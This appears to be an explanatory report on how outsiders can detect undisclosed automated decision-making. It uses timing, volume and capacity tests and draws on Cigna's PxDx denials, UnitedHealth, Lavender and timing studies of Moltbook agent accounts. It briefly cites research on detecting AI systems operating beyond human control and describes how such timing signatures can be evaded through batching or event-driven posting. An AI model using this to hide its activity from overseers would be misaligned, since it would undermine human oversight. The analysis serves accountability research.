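# Detecting hidden automation in organizations from the outside

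## What hidden automation is and what outsiders can see of it

Hidden automation is decision-making by software that an organization presents as the work of people or does not disclose. The software may be a large language model (a system trained on text that can write and answer in ordinary language) or a few fixed rules run against a database. Welfare agencies, employers and lenders already use both in decisions about individuals, and a growing body of law requires a person to take a real part in those decisions. Checking whether a person did so normally means asking the organization or inspecting its records. Outside detection is the attempt to find out without doing either, using what outsiders can already see: how fast answers come, at what hours, in what words, and from how many staff.

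Nevada's employment department is a useful example because reporters have described how it handles appeals from people who dispute its decisions on unemployment benefits. A state employee called a referee holds a hearing, takes evidence and issues a written decision within 30 days. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the department has contracted for a $2.6 million Google system that reviews the hearing record, checks Nevada law and produces a ruling, which the referee must sign off on. Its director, Christopher Sewell, says a human has to review everything the department does with AI. A later opinion column in the same publication, *Wrong answers, faster*, describes the tool as in use and complains that claimants may not know about it and cannot opt out.

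Nevada announced its system, so it does not count as hidden automation. But suppose an office in another state bought the same product without announcing it, and its website still promised that trained referees decide every appeal. A claimant would see a hearing date, a decision date and a letter. With some effort, an outsider could collect a few hundred letters, compare the dates, read the office's budget and job advertisements, and perhaps find the contract in the state's procurement records. The outsider could not see the facts that would settle whether a person decided the appeals: what the draft said when it reached the referee, how long the referee kept it open, and how often referees changed drafts.

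### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means giving a machine the authority to decide, rather than using it to search, draft or advise. A scale of four steps covers most of what organizations do. At the lowest step, drafting, the machine prepares material and a person decides. Utah's unemployment office works this way, according to its supplier, Novatio Solutions. The company's press release, *Novatio Deploys AI-Powered Adjudication Assistant to Help Utah Modernize Unemployment Claims Processing* (2026), describes a system that questions claimants and gives adjudicators a summary, a timeline and legal pointers. At the second step, recommendation, the machine proposes an outcome, and a person weighs it against the case and may reject it. At the third, nominal approval, a person still signs but doesn't examine the case.

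The most extreme case is full automation, with nobody involved. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant came close to this, and did so openly. The legal scholar Gaffley explains in *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* that regulations from 2022 treated the results of automated bank and database checks as definitive in many cases. By 2022, the number of recipients had fallen to 5.6 million, from 16 million at the start. In January 2025 the High Court declared the regulations behind those checks invalid, and the government appealed.

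Some systems seem to fall between the steps. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, distinguishes a person who approves each action from one who sets limits in advance and supervises what the machine does within them. It argues that most disputes about "human oversight" are about which of the two is meant. In a benefits office, a manager who sets the rules and watches the weekly totals has not looked at anyone's claim, so from the claimant's side this is fairly clearly full automation.

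Recommendation and nominal approval are hard to tell apart, partly because an office can slip from one to the other without anyone choosing to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that case-by-case human control turns into rubber-stamping when there are many cases to review, and cites a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves. The same seems to have happened among employers. The law firm DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026) summarizes an inquiry by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, which found that most employers believed their hiring tools only supported decisions, while the evidence showed the tools were making them. The ICO's own *Recruitment rewired* is a little more cautious, saying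 that many employers are "likely" relying on solely automated decisions. Either way, an organization can mislead the public about who decides even when its managers believe what they say.

An agreement limiting delegation would forbid full automation and nominal human approval for the decisions it covers, but would still allow AI to draft and recommend. California's SB 947 requires a human in the loop when employers fire or discipline workers. National Law Review's *US Employers Face Evolving State Obligations for Human Resources AI* lists it as enacted on 30 September 2026 and in force from July 2027. British law permits solely automated decisions but requires safeguards for them. As the law firm Stevens & Bolton reads the ICO's draft guidance, a firm avoids those safeguards only if its reviewer has real authority, understands the output and can override it. Both laws aim to protect the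 people affected by the decisions; the office of Sen. McNerney, who sponsored the California bill, speaks of preventing harm to workers from "robo bosses". Governments might want to limit each other's delegation for a different reason. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control, describes institutions whose staff gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. One of its examples is a defence ministry's logistics. Two rival governments could each prefer that neither let this happen in its armed forces, provided each could check on the other.

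Such an agreement would also have to specify which decision it refers to. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that helps select welfare claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* quotes the department's assurance that a member of staff will always decide the selected cases. That can be true even if the model in effect decides who faces a review.

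### The signs and who can see them

A sign here means a pattern, visible from outside an organization, that is more likely if machines make the decisions than if people do. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), a study of online markets, uses the careful phrase "automation-consistent behavior" for such patterns, and a single sign rarely supports a stronger claim.

Observers differ greatly in the evidence they can obtain. Bollinger and colleagues sort the traces of AI systems into open ones, which anybody can collect; semi-open ones, which require access to a platform or network; and closed ones, which require internal access, legal process or physical presence. The table takes the same approach to seven kinds of sign, showing what each of four observers could plausibly obtain. Local law will change some entries.

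| Sign | The public | A regulator | A supplier | A foreign state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and volume | Dates on one's own case; published totals | Time stamps for every case, if the law lets it demand them | Number and timing of requests to its software | Published totals; perhaps network traffic |
| Activity times | Time stamps on letters, emails and postings | Log-in and case records | Hours at which requests arrive | Public time stamps; perhaps network traffic |
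| Text | Letters received; published rulings | All rulings, with earlier drafts | Inputs and outputs, unless the customer has switched off logging | Published text |
| Accidental traces | Leftover phrases, exposed files, leaked access keys | The same, plus what an inspection turns up | Faults and misconfigurations in its own product | The same as the public, plus its own intelligence |
| Prices (for sellers, not benefits offices) | Posted prices | Transaction records | Clients' prices, if it sells pricing software | Posted prices |
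| Staffing and spending | Budgets, contracts, job advertisements | Payroll and work rosters | Its own invoices | Published budgets and contracts |
| Replies to test requests | Replies to anyone entitled to apply | Replies to its own tests, where it has the power to run them | Test requests, mixed in with ordinary ones | Replies to people who can plausibly apply |

Suppliers hold the richest evidence. When an office rents a language model over the internet, each step of the model's work produces a request that the provider can log, which gives the provider information about the office that claimants don't have. But suppliers have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and Bollinger and colleagues note that some providers let business customers disable the logging of inputs and outputs. Suppliers do publish advertising. Novatio Solutions, for example, named Utah as a client and described the product,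 which is enough to show that the office uses AI and roughly at which step.

Spending on automation is among the easier things for the public to find. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reports that US states are spending millions of dollars on AI to scan food-benefit applications. Some governments also publish lists of the systems they use. A British register of algorithmic tools used in central government held more than 100 systems by November 2025, according to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). Colorado may soon require disclosure case by case. Duane Morris' *Colorado’s Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* describes draft rules that would require a company to tell a rejected applicant what parts the AI tool and the human reviewers played. Registers are a good first place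 for an investigator to look, but an organization that conceals its automation is unlikely to list it.

A foreign state has the information available to the public as well as its own monitoring tools, which arms control treaties call national technical means. These tools might detect traffic from the office to a known provider of inference (the running of a trained model to produce outputs). Bollinger and colleagues consider such traffic a promising lead, but note that so many legitimate users now generate it that volume alone is weak evidence of hidden automation. If the office runs its model on its own machines, it leaves almost no visible traces.

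### Terms for weighing a sign

A *baseline* is what the same organization, or a comparable one, looked like when people certainly made the decisions. *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (Route Fifty, 2025) reports one from the department's chief information officer, who said a referee needed 15 minutes to write a very simple determination and up to a day for a complicated one. A *confounder* is another cause that produces the same sign as automation. For example, Nevada's pandemic backlog, once more than 40,000 appeals, has since subsided, and a shorter queue leads to earlier decisions even if referees write every word.

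The remaining terms describe how well a test works. To illustrate them with invented numbers, suppose an investigator flags any benefits office that usually rules on the day of the hearing.

- *Sensitivity* is the share of truly automated cases that a test flags. If software decides in 100 offices and the test flags 80 of them, its sensitivity is 80%.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of human-run cases that the test wrongly flags. If referees decide in another 100 offices and the test flags 10, the rate is 10%.
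- The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the sign is under automation than under human decision, here 80% divided by 10%, or 8.
- The *base rate* is the share of organizations that are automated before anyone looks at a sign. If software decides in 5 of every 100 benefits offices, the base rate is 5%.

The base rate matters because, where it is low, even a good test can flag more innocent offices than automated ones. It is also the number investigators know least about. The ICO cites a 2024 survey in which 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported automated decision-making. These figures are self-reported, and the ICO adds that many firms label their systems "decision support" instead. The ICO infers that true automation is rare, since many systems keep a human involved. Its own recruitment inquiry gives reason to doubt this, because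 the label there did not match the practice.

### Why AI use is not yet delegation

Three claims are easy to confuse: that an organization used AI, that the AI made the decision, and that no person reviewed it. Most signs visible from outside give direct evidence about only the first.

AI phrasing in an office's letters can be strong evidence that the office uses AI but very weak evidence that software makes its decisions. Suppose such phrasing appears in the letters of 90 out of 100 offices where software decides, 75 out of 100 where referees decide but let AI draft, and 5 out of 100 that use no AI. The phrasing is then 18 times as likely in offices where software decides as in offices without AI, but only 1.2 times as likely as in offices where AI just drafts. This second likelihood ratio gets closer to 1 as AI drafting becomes more common.

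Much AI use is shallow. In *Adoption Telemetry*, the consultant Damon Young (2026) cites monitoring data in which 57% of workers who used AI spent under 1% of their working hours in AI tools. The data come from a company that sells workplace monitoring, so the exact percentage deserves some caution. More usefully, Young observes that an employer's own usage dashboard counts an employee as an active user whether they try an assistant twice a week or it has changed their whole job. An outsider with a leaked licence count would know even less about how deeply employees use AI.

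Organizations can also delegate decisions to software without using AI to write text. South Africa's grant checks needed no language model, so a search for AI-written text could have missed one of the clearest cases of delegation on record. Conversely, *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes a program that US disability examiners must use, which generates a standardized explanation of each decision even though a person answers the questions behind it.

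An outsider who knows only that a person checked an AI's decision in five minutes cannot tell whether the check was a real review or nominal approval. Route Fifty reported in 2025 that Nevada's AI tool for unemployment appeals took two minutes to produce a decision and that the referee took another three to five to check it. The article described the tool as already in use, but The Nevada Independent later found that the department was still testing it on old appeals, and a spokesperson put the human review at 10 to 30 minutes. A critic quoted in Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* argued that the promised savings appear only if the review is "very cursory". That suspicion is fair, but a short review is not necessarily a cursory one. Nevada's referees conduct the hearings themselves and, after hours of testimony, may need only five minutes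 to see that a draft is wrong, whereas a clerk who first sees the case on the screen could hardly do the same.

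## Checking whether decisions come too fast for human review

Simple arithmetic can sometimes show that an organization makes decisions too fast for a person to really review them. A referee may be able to check a draft ruling in five minutes, but nobody can read one in a second, so the minimum time for a real review lies somewhere in between.

### The capacity test

The arithmetic divides all the time reviewers could have worked by the number of decisions they supposedly made:

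reviewers × working hours × 3,600 ÷ decisions = the most seconds a person can have spent on each

Suppose ten referees each work 160 hours a month and their office issues 400 rulings. They could spend up to four hours on each ruling, which is no cause for suspicion. If the office issues 40,000 rulings, they have at most 144 seconds for each. Nevada's baseline is 15 minutes for the simplest determinations, and at that pace ten people could not write 40,000 rulings in a month, though they might glance at that many drafts.

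The result is the most time reviewers could spend on each decision, on average. The true average is lower because reviewers take breaks and do other work. They can spend longer than average on some cases only by spending less on others. An investigator who is unsure how many reviewers there are should use a high estimate, so that nobody can blame a failed test on an undercount. The count of decisions should include only those the organization attributes to people. For example, it should exclude routine claims that an insurer openly lets software approve, since the insurer hasn't promised that anyone reads them.

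The test counts a whole month's work, so releasing a week of human decisions in one batch does not distort the result, and an organization cannot pass by holding back instant decisions for a few days. But passing is weak evidence of careful review, because reviewers who had ten minutes for each case may have spent only five seconds on it.

### The denials at Cigna

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, 2023) describes PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", a claims system at the American health insurer Cigna. Cigna keeps a list of tests and procedures, with the diagnoses for which it considers each one acceptable. When a doctor bills for a treatment, software checks the procedure and diagnosis against the list. If they match, Cigna pays. If they don't, the software marks the claim for denial, and a medical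 director (a doctor Cigna employs to review claims) signs off on it electronically as part of a batch. Insurance rules in many states require a medical director to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

According to internal records seen by reporters, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of review. One former Cigna doctor described a faster pace of 50 claims in ten seconds.

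The records also list how many cases each medical director handled. One denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month, which leaves at most 9.6 seconds per claim over 160 working hours. Two others denied more than 80,000 and more than 63,000 claims over two months, which leaves at most about 14 and 18 seconds per claim, respectively. These limits are much higher than 1.2 seconds and assume that the doctors did nothing else all day, but they are still too short for opening and reading a patient's file. The volume figures therefore cast serious doubt on the review even if the 1.2-second figure is wrong.

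Both figures, however, came from inside the company. The time per claim is the stronger evidence but harder to obtain, because only Cigna's own systems could record it. A regulator could demand the number of denials per doctor, and patients could in principle help estimate it. Nick van Terheyden, a patient whose claim Cigna denied, received a letter with a medical director's signature. If Cigna issued 150,000 such denials a month, and the same name appeared on 40% of a fair sample of the letters, that doctor would have signed about 60,000 a month. An investigator would still need to find the monthly total, and the letters patients volunteer may not be a fair sample.

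The total number of denials, without the reviewers' names, would probably not have looked suspicious. If Cigna had 100 medical directors (a hypothetical number) sharing 150,000 denials a month equally, each director could have spent up to 6.4 minutes per denial. The test works much better on individual reviewers than on a whole organization, because a few people may sign most of the decisions.

### What Cigna says its doctors do

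Cigna disputes this account of PxDx. In a fact sheet on its website, Cigna says the system covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as vitamin D screening, and reviews claims only after treatment. The company pays 94% of the claims automatically, and denials make up less than 1% of all claims it handles. Medical directors individually review the claims whose codes don't match, receiving no more than 50 at a time, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*.

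In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarized their cases, Cigna's lawyers wrote that a medical director looks at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. They called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but offered no other number.

The limit of 50 claims at a time is weak evidence of real review, since a doctor spending 1.2 seconds per claim would finish a batch in a minute. Cigna's better argument is that the check is simple. Its experts have already decided which diagnoses justify a vitamin D test, and a doctor may need only a few seconds to confirm that a claim lists none of them. How long a review must take depends on what the reviewer is supposed to decide. Nine seconds might be enough to confirm a mismatch between two codes, but not to judge whether a particular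 patient needed a test. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors who rubber-stamped the software's output would have trouble complying with state law, which requires them to evaluate each case objectively and flexibly.

Cigna also compares PxDx to the way Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, handles wrongly coded claims. ProPublica responds that Medicare's automatic system stops payments for wrongly coded claims but does not reject claims on medical grounds.

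Van Terheyden's appeal shows that closer human review does not always produce a better decision. His $350 vitamin D test had found a deficiency, but a second Cigna doctor reviewed the case and upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no deficiency before the test. An independent reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. They alleged that their insurance policies promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity, but that PxDx did so in practice. Judge Dale Drozd ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss the case in the court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). At that stage, a judge generally assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount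 to a violation.

Cigna argued that it had kept its promise because doctors used the system. But Drozd held that a policy that requires a medical director to decide does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also reasoned that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. This gives some legal support to treating short review times as a sign of nominal approval, though Drozd accepted the 1.2-second figure only for the sake of argument.

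Judge Drozd dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the policy terms that entitled them to payment. He let three of them continue with a claim that Cigna had breached its duties as administrator of their health plans, and two of those three also continue with a claim under California's unfair competition law.

The other three plaintiffs could not pursue those claims because, on the evidence before the court, PxDx had never handled their bills. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial generates a separate letter and that no such letters existed for these patients, and the plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary. So half of the people who had come forward as victims of the system had apparently never been subject to it. Even strong evidence that an organization automates many decisions may not show whether software decided a particular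 person's case.

According to the complaint, another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, received a denial letter in 2016 indicating that PxDx had reviewed his claim, but he learned of Cigna's practice only from ProPublica's 2023 article. Cigna (2025) denies sending him that letter in its formal answer to the complaint.

The case is still far from a verdict. The *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026) records that Abbas, one of the three remaining plaintiffs, left by agreement in August 2026. Later that month, in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked the judge to make 29 October 2026 the deadline for the plaintiffs' class certification brief, which requests permission to sue on behalf of other patients. Written arguments on that request would run until March 2027, and an earlier order schedules the trial for November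 2027. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, some of which may show how long its doctors spent. The 1.2 seconds is still only a reported figure, and Cigna disputes it.

### Nominal approval without AI

Cigna says PxDx does not use AI, and this is believable. Checking codes against a list requires no trained model, and Cigna adopted the system more than a decade ago, long before large language models were available. Press coverage still often treats PxDx as a story about AI. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), for example, includes a picture caption saying that the plaintiffs accuse Cigna of using AI to deny claims.

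Cigna (2023) also denies that the software is an algorithm. This is hard to accept, since a fixed procedure for comparing codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense. The label matters less than the software's use. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna admits using PxDx "to determine whether claims for certain services are medically necessary".

If ProPublica's account is right, people approved the denials only nominally. The payments were fully automated, as Cigna openly says. The capacity test can help show that no person reviewed a decision, but it cannot show whether the machine was a language model or a table of codes. A rule that restricted only AI would not cover PxDx.

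### Denial rates and reversals at UnitedHealth

The public evidence about UnitedHealth, another large American insurer, concerned the outcomes of decisions rather than the time spent on them. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict, which compares a patient with past patients to estimate how long they will need care after leaving hospital. Critics suspected that the company was cutting off payment when the predicted time ran out, whatever the patient's condition.

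In *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of requests for post-acute care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for skilled nursing homes was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019. The company was automating parts of its process during these years. According to NFP, an insurance broker, a Senate committee report found that AI-based claims software had contributed to a surge in denials at the largest insurers.

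A jump in denials is good evidence that the process changed, but weaker evidence that it was automated. An insurer could double its denial rate by telling human reviewers to be stricter. The year 2020 is also a poor baseline, because the pandemic disrupted both hospital care and insurers' rules. The subcommittee obtained the figures from the insurers it was investigating, so they aren't really outside evidence either.

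The second sign was how often denials were reversed on appeal. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, patients' families alleged that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. If so, many of the original decisions were bad. But people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate is a poor guide to how many unchallenged denials were wrong. The same problem would arise at Cigna, which expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. Hurried human reviewers would also have many denials reversed, so a high reversal rate doesn't establish that the decisions were automated.

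UnitedHealth says that physicians, not nH Predict, make coverage decisions, using Medicare's criteria. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the families' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue. As in the Cigna case, the company's own documents were important because they told patients that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Without such a promise, an insurer would have been harder to sue on these grounds.

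### Approval times in Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli and Palestinian news outlet, reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. It cited six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, even though, by their account, the military knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

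The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the conditions of international law and the military's own rules.

Outsiders cannot settle this disagreement with the capacity test. They can count some of the strikes, but they don't know how many officers approved targets or how many proposals those officers rejected. Even with that information, they might find nothing unusual. One officer spoke of handling dozens of targets a day. At 48 targets in an eight-hour shift, an officer would have ten minutes for each, thirty times as long as the reported check. The evidence of a cursory check in Gaza comes entirely from people who say they took part, whereas at Cigna the volume alone was suspicious once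 reporters had it.

### How well delay predicts automation

Investigators could judge timing much better if they had many decisions for which they knew both the delay and whether a machine decided. The European Union's Digital Services Act comes close to providing this for content moderation. It requires online platforms, except the smallest, to send the European Commission a record when they remove or restrict a user's content. The Commission publishes these records, which number in the billions, in a transparency database. The platform declares in each record whether automated tools detected the content and whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated, and gives the dates of the content and the restriction.

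A researcher can therefore compare the delays of decisions with different labels. Suppose a platform removed 90% of posts on the day they appeared when its decisions were fully automated, and 60% when moderators decided. Same-day removal would be only 1.5 times as likely under automation, so even this large difference would make a poor test. The result would also vary with the content. Moderators may rush to remove a terrorist video, while an automated system may find a copyright violation years after somebody posted it.

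The database records these events only by day, so a removal after two seconds looks the same as one after ten hours. The delay also runs from the date of the content, not from when somebody reported it or software flagged it. More precise times could reveal removals within seconds of posting, which would be strong evidence of automated detection because users would hardly have had time to complain. Such removals would not prove that software also made the decision, since a moderator could have been waiting for its alert.

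The labels are a bigger concern, because the platforms supply them. *The Digital Services Act's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) examined 353 million records from the eight largest social media platforms in the database's first 100 days. It found a considerable share of the data inconsistent, with the most inconsistencies at X, formerly Twitter. A test built on these records would partly measure how platforms fill in the form. Nominal approval would also be hard to detect, since "partially automated" can describe both a moderator who reads each flagged post and one who accepts whatever the software proposes.

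## Reading the times at which an organization acts

Outsiders can measure a delay only if they know when the case came in. Often they know only when the organization acted, from the time stamp on a letter, a posting or a software change. A long list of these times can still help them detect automation, because people sleep, break for lunch and take weekends off, while a program can run continuously.

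### Two measures of timing

*24-hour entropy* measures how evenly activity spreads over the day. An investigator finds the share *p* of all actions that falls in each of the 24 hours and calculates:

normalized entropy = −Σ (p × log p) ÷ log 24

The result is 0 if everything happens in the same hour of the day and 1 if every hour has an equal share.

The *coefficient of variation* measures how irregular the gaps between consecutive actions are. It is the standard deviation of the gaps (roughly, their typical distance from the average) divided by the average gap. Evenly spaced actions have a coefficient of 0. Because the measure is a ratio, we can use it to compare an office that acts every few minutes with one that acts every few days.

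The table applies both measures to two invented series of ten actions.

| | Scheduled program | Office worker |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 00:10, 05:00, 10:10, 15:00, 20:10 | 09:00, 09:30, 11:00, 14:00, 16:00 |
| Tuesday | 01:00, 06:10, 11:00, 16:10, 21:00 | 09:00, 10:00, 11:30, 14:30, 16:30 |
| Average gap | 5.0 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Standard deviation of the gaps | 10 minutes | 4.8 hours |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.03 | 1.38 |
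| Normalized entropy | 0.72 | 0.49 |

The program scores 0.72 on entropy because ten actions can fall in at most ten different hours of the day. After five days it will have acted once in each hour of the day, and its entropy will be 1. The worker can never score above 0.65, the maximum for anyone who acts only within the same eight hours.

Both measures can be misleading. A program that runs every four hours from midnight is active in only six of the day's 24 hours, so its entropy is 0.56, which may be lower than a busy office worker's. The worker's high coefficient comes almost entirely from the 17-hour gap between Monday and Tuesday. Without that gap it falls to 0.46, so an investigator needs to decide in advance how to treat nights and weekends.

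A program may also have no schedule and instead answer each letter as soon as it arrives. If letters arrive at random at a steady average rate, the standard deviation of the gaps between them equals the average gap, so the coefficient is 1 for both the letters and the replies. If people write to the office only during the day, the replies will also stop at night, which lowers their entropy and pushes the coefficient above 1. On both measures, this fully automated office would look like one where a person answers the letters.

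### Sorting the accounts on Moltbook

Researchers have tried to use timing to separate machine activity from human activity on Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026 for AI agents (programs built on a language model that can act on their own). Only agents were supposed to be able to post, but owners could tell their agents what to write, and a security flaw let people post as any agent. This hidden human activity is the reverse of hidden automation, but timing could in principle expose either.

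Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that wakes an agent on a schedule called a heartbeat. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals and that a person's prompting would make the intervals irregular. Li collected 226,938 posts by 55,932 accounts over fourteen days, then calculated the coefficient of variation of the intervals for the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts. Li classified the 15.3% of these accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% above 1.0 as human-influenced, while the remaining 29.9% fell in between. Li used these labels to argue that people drove most of the forum's famous trends, such as agents founding a religion or declaring hostility to humanity.

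The cut-off at 1.0 is hard to defend, because random arrivals also produce a value of 1. The median account scored 1.08, about what a program reacting to random events would score. An account with five posts has only four gaps, so one long pause can decide the result. When Li extended the study from ten days to fourteen, some accounts that had looked regular no longer did, which lowered the autonomous share by 4.7 percentage points before new accounts made up the difference.

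Even the length of the heartbeat is uncertain. Li gives a minimum of four hours, but *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a study of the forum over 40 days, gives a default of 30 minutes. The accounts Li considered autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, which fits the shorter interval better, since one post every four hours makes only six a day. Moltbook changed its instructions to agents several times, so both figures may have been right at different times.

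Li could not check the labels against accounts known to be autonomous or human-run, because none were available. Two other possible signs of human involvement, the wording of the posts and the owners' Twitter profiles, were not associated with timing. Li takes this to mean that each sign reflects a different aspect of human involvement, but the same result would appear if timing did not measure human involvement at all. The case for the method therefore depends mainly on what happened after an outage.

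### The shutdown as a test

A security breach took Moltbook offline for 44 hours, according to Li. When the forum reopened on 3 February, the agents' old credentials no longer worked, and owners had to re-authenticate them by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% "overall". Li concludes that human-operated accounts returned first and that this validates the timing measure.

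After the reset, a person had to reconnect each account, so the first to return were those whose owners were paying attention. That could explain the order of return even if the measure were wrong. Attentive owners may well prompt their agents more often, but they may also run the busiest automated accounts. Li observes that promoters moved fastest after the restart, and promotion is easy to automate. An outage that stopped only programs or only people would have been a much better test.

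The outage may also have made regular accounts look irregular. If a program posts exactly every four hours, ten times before a 44-hour outage and ten times after it, the long gap raises its coefficient from 0 to 1.46, which would put it among the human-influenced accounts. It would need 77 regular gaps to get back below 1.0, and fourteen days with such an outage have room for only 73. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but does not mention removing the outage. If the outage stayed in, every agent that kept strictly to a four-hour schedule on both sides of it would have counted as human-influenced. Accounts that came back within six hours are especially likely to have posted on both sides. Li could have avoided the problem by classifying accounts using only their posts from before the outage and then checking which ones returned first.

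The comparison figure of 36.9% is also puzzling, because Li's overall share of irregular accounts is 54.8% and Li does not explain the lower number. It may come from an earlier version of the analysis, which Li says found less human influence. With 54.8% as the baseline, irregular accounts were 1.6 times as common among the early returners as they were overall, rather than 2.4 times. The difference is still clear, but the outage gap alone might produce it.

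Li also reports that 47.9% of accounts active from 3 to 6 February were autonomous, up from 9.2% before the shutdown. Li attributes the rise to heartbeat-driven agents, which needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed before the human operators did. This contradicts the paper's claim that human-operated accounts returned first, yet Li treats both results as support for the method.

The outage dates don't fit either. Li's start and end times are about 68 hours apart, not 44. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026), a study of individual Moltbook agents, quotes posts dated 1 and 2 February, when the forum was offline according to those times. Li acknowledges working under extreme time pressure, with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain. For now, the shutdown is weak evidence that irregular timing identifies people.

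*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) appears to find far less human control on the forum than Li did, but much of the disagreement may come from which accounts each study counted. The study used timing to remove possibly human-run accounts from a sample of 10,659 agents in Moltbook's first week. One filter removed 8.8% of them, and a more aggressive one, based on how much the gaps between posts varied, removed 20.1%, or 2,142 agents. But the second filter needs at least two gaps to compare, and only 4,197 of the agents had posted the three or more times this requires. The 2,142 removed would be about half of those 4,197, which is close to Li's figure.

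### Irregular but automated

Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents that were still posting or commenting near the end of the study's 40 days. Of these, 99 scored above the study's cut-off for irregularity, 0.7. Yet the agents were obviously not people typing, since their median gaps between actions were under four minutes and the busiest agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds.

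The agents acted in bursts separated by long silences, and 26% of all the gaps between an agent's consecutive actions were shorter than a second. If each agent had watched the forum and decided separately about every post, its gaps should have followed the pattern of random arrivals, so the agents were not reacting to posts one at a time.

A program that works in batches can have a high coefficient of variation even when its schedule is perfectly regular. Suppose an agent wakes every 30 minutes and posts five comments one second apart. The gaps between its comments have a coefficient of 2.0, but if an investigator counts each burst as a single action, the coefficient is 0. A high coefficient alone is therefore poor evidence that a person is involved. This does not directly refute Li, who left comments out of the calculation because agents often write them in reaction to others.

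Lewis argues that regular timing is stronger evidence of automation than irregular timing is of its absence. Hardly anyone would post exactly on the hour and half-hour, day and night, for a week. But an agent can depart from its schedule for many reasons: another user mentions it, a service rejects a request and the agent tries again, or its owner's laptop shuts down. It can also start on time and decide not to post.

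Lewis looks for gaps too short for a person rather than for regularity. An agent called eudaemon_0 posted two comments, of 704 and 763 characters, less than a thousandth of a second apart. Nobody types that fast, but a person could have written both comments beforehand and had a script submit them. Regular timing calls for the same caution, because an office's mail system may send letters every hour, whoever wrote them. Regularity is good evidence that software sends the letters, but much weaker evidence that software decides their content.

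A timing test will therefore have low sensitivity to hidden automation. It can catch a program that runs on a simple schedule, but it will miss programs that wait for work to arrive or handle it in batches.

### From one account to a whole organization

The Moltbook studies measured accounts one at a time, but an organization's output mixes the work of many people. When many independent streams of activity combine, the gaps between events look random, even if each stream is perfectly regular. Fifty referees would therefore have a combined coefficient of about 1 during working hours, and so would fifty programs running on separate schedules. The coefficient is useful only if an outsider can separate the streams, for example by the signature on a letter, the account that made a software change, or the type of decision.

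Entropy remains more useful when many people's actions are mixed together. If all the staff work the same eight hours, their combined entropy cannot exceed 0.65, however many of them there are. If software then sends a fifth of the letters, spread evenly around the clock, the entropy can rise to 0.81. Night shifts or staff in another time zone could have the same effect, so a change from the organization's own baseline matters more than the level. Night activity is stronger evidence of automation at a benefits office that suddenly starts issuing rulings at 3 a.m. than at a hospital that has always worked at night.

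Public holidays and strikes are closer to a fair test than the Moltbook reset, because they stop people without stopping programs. If an office keeps issuing rulings at its usual rate while its referees are on strike, either somebody is covering for them or they were not needed. The investigator would have to allow for rulings that were finished before the strike but not yet issued.

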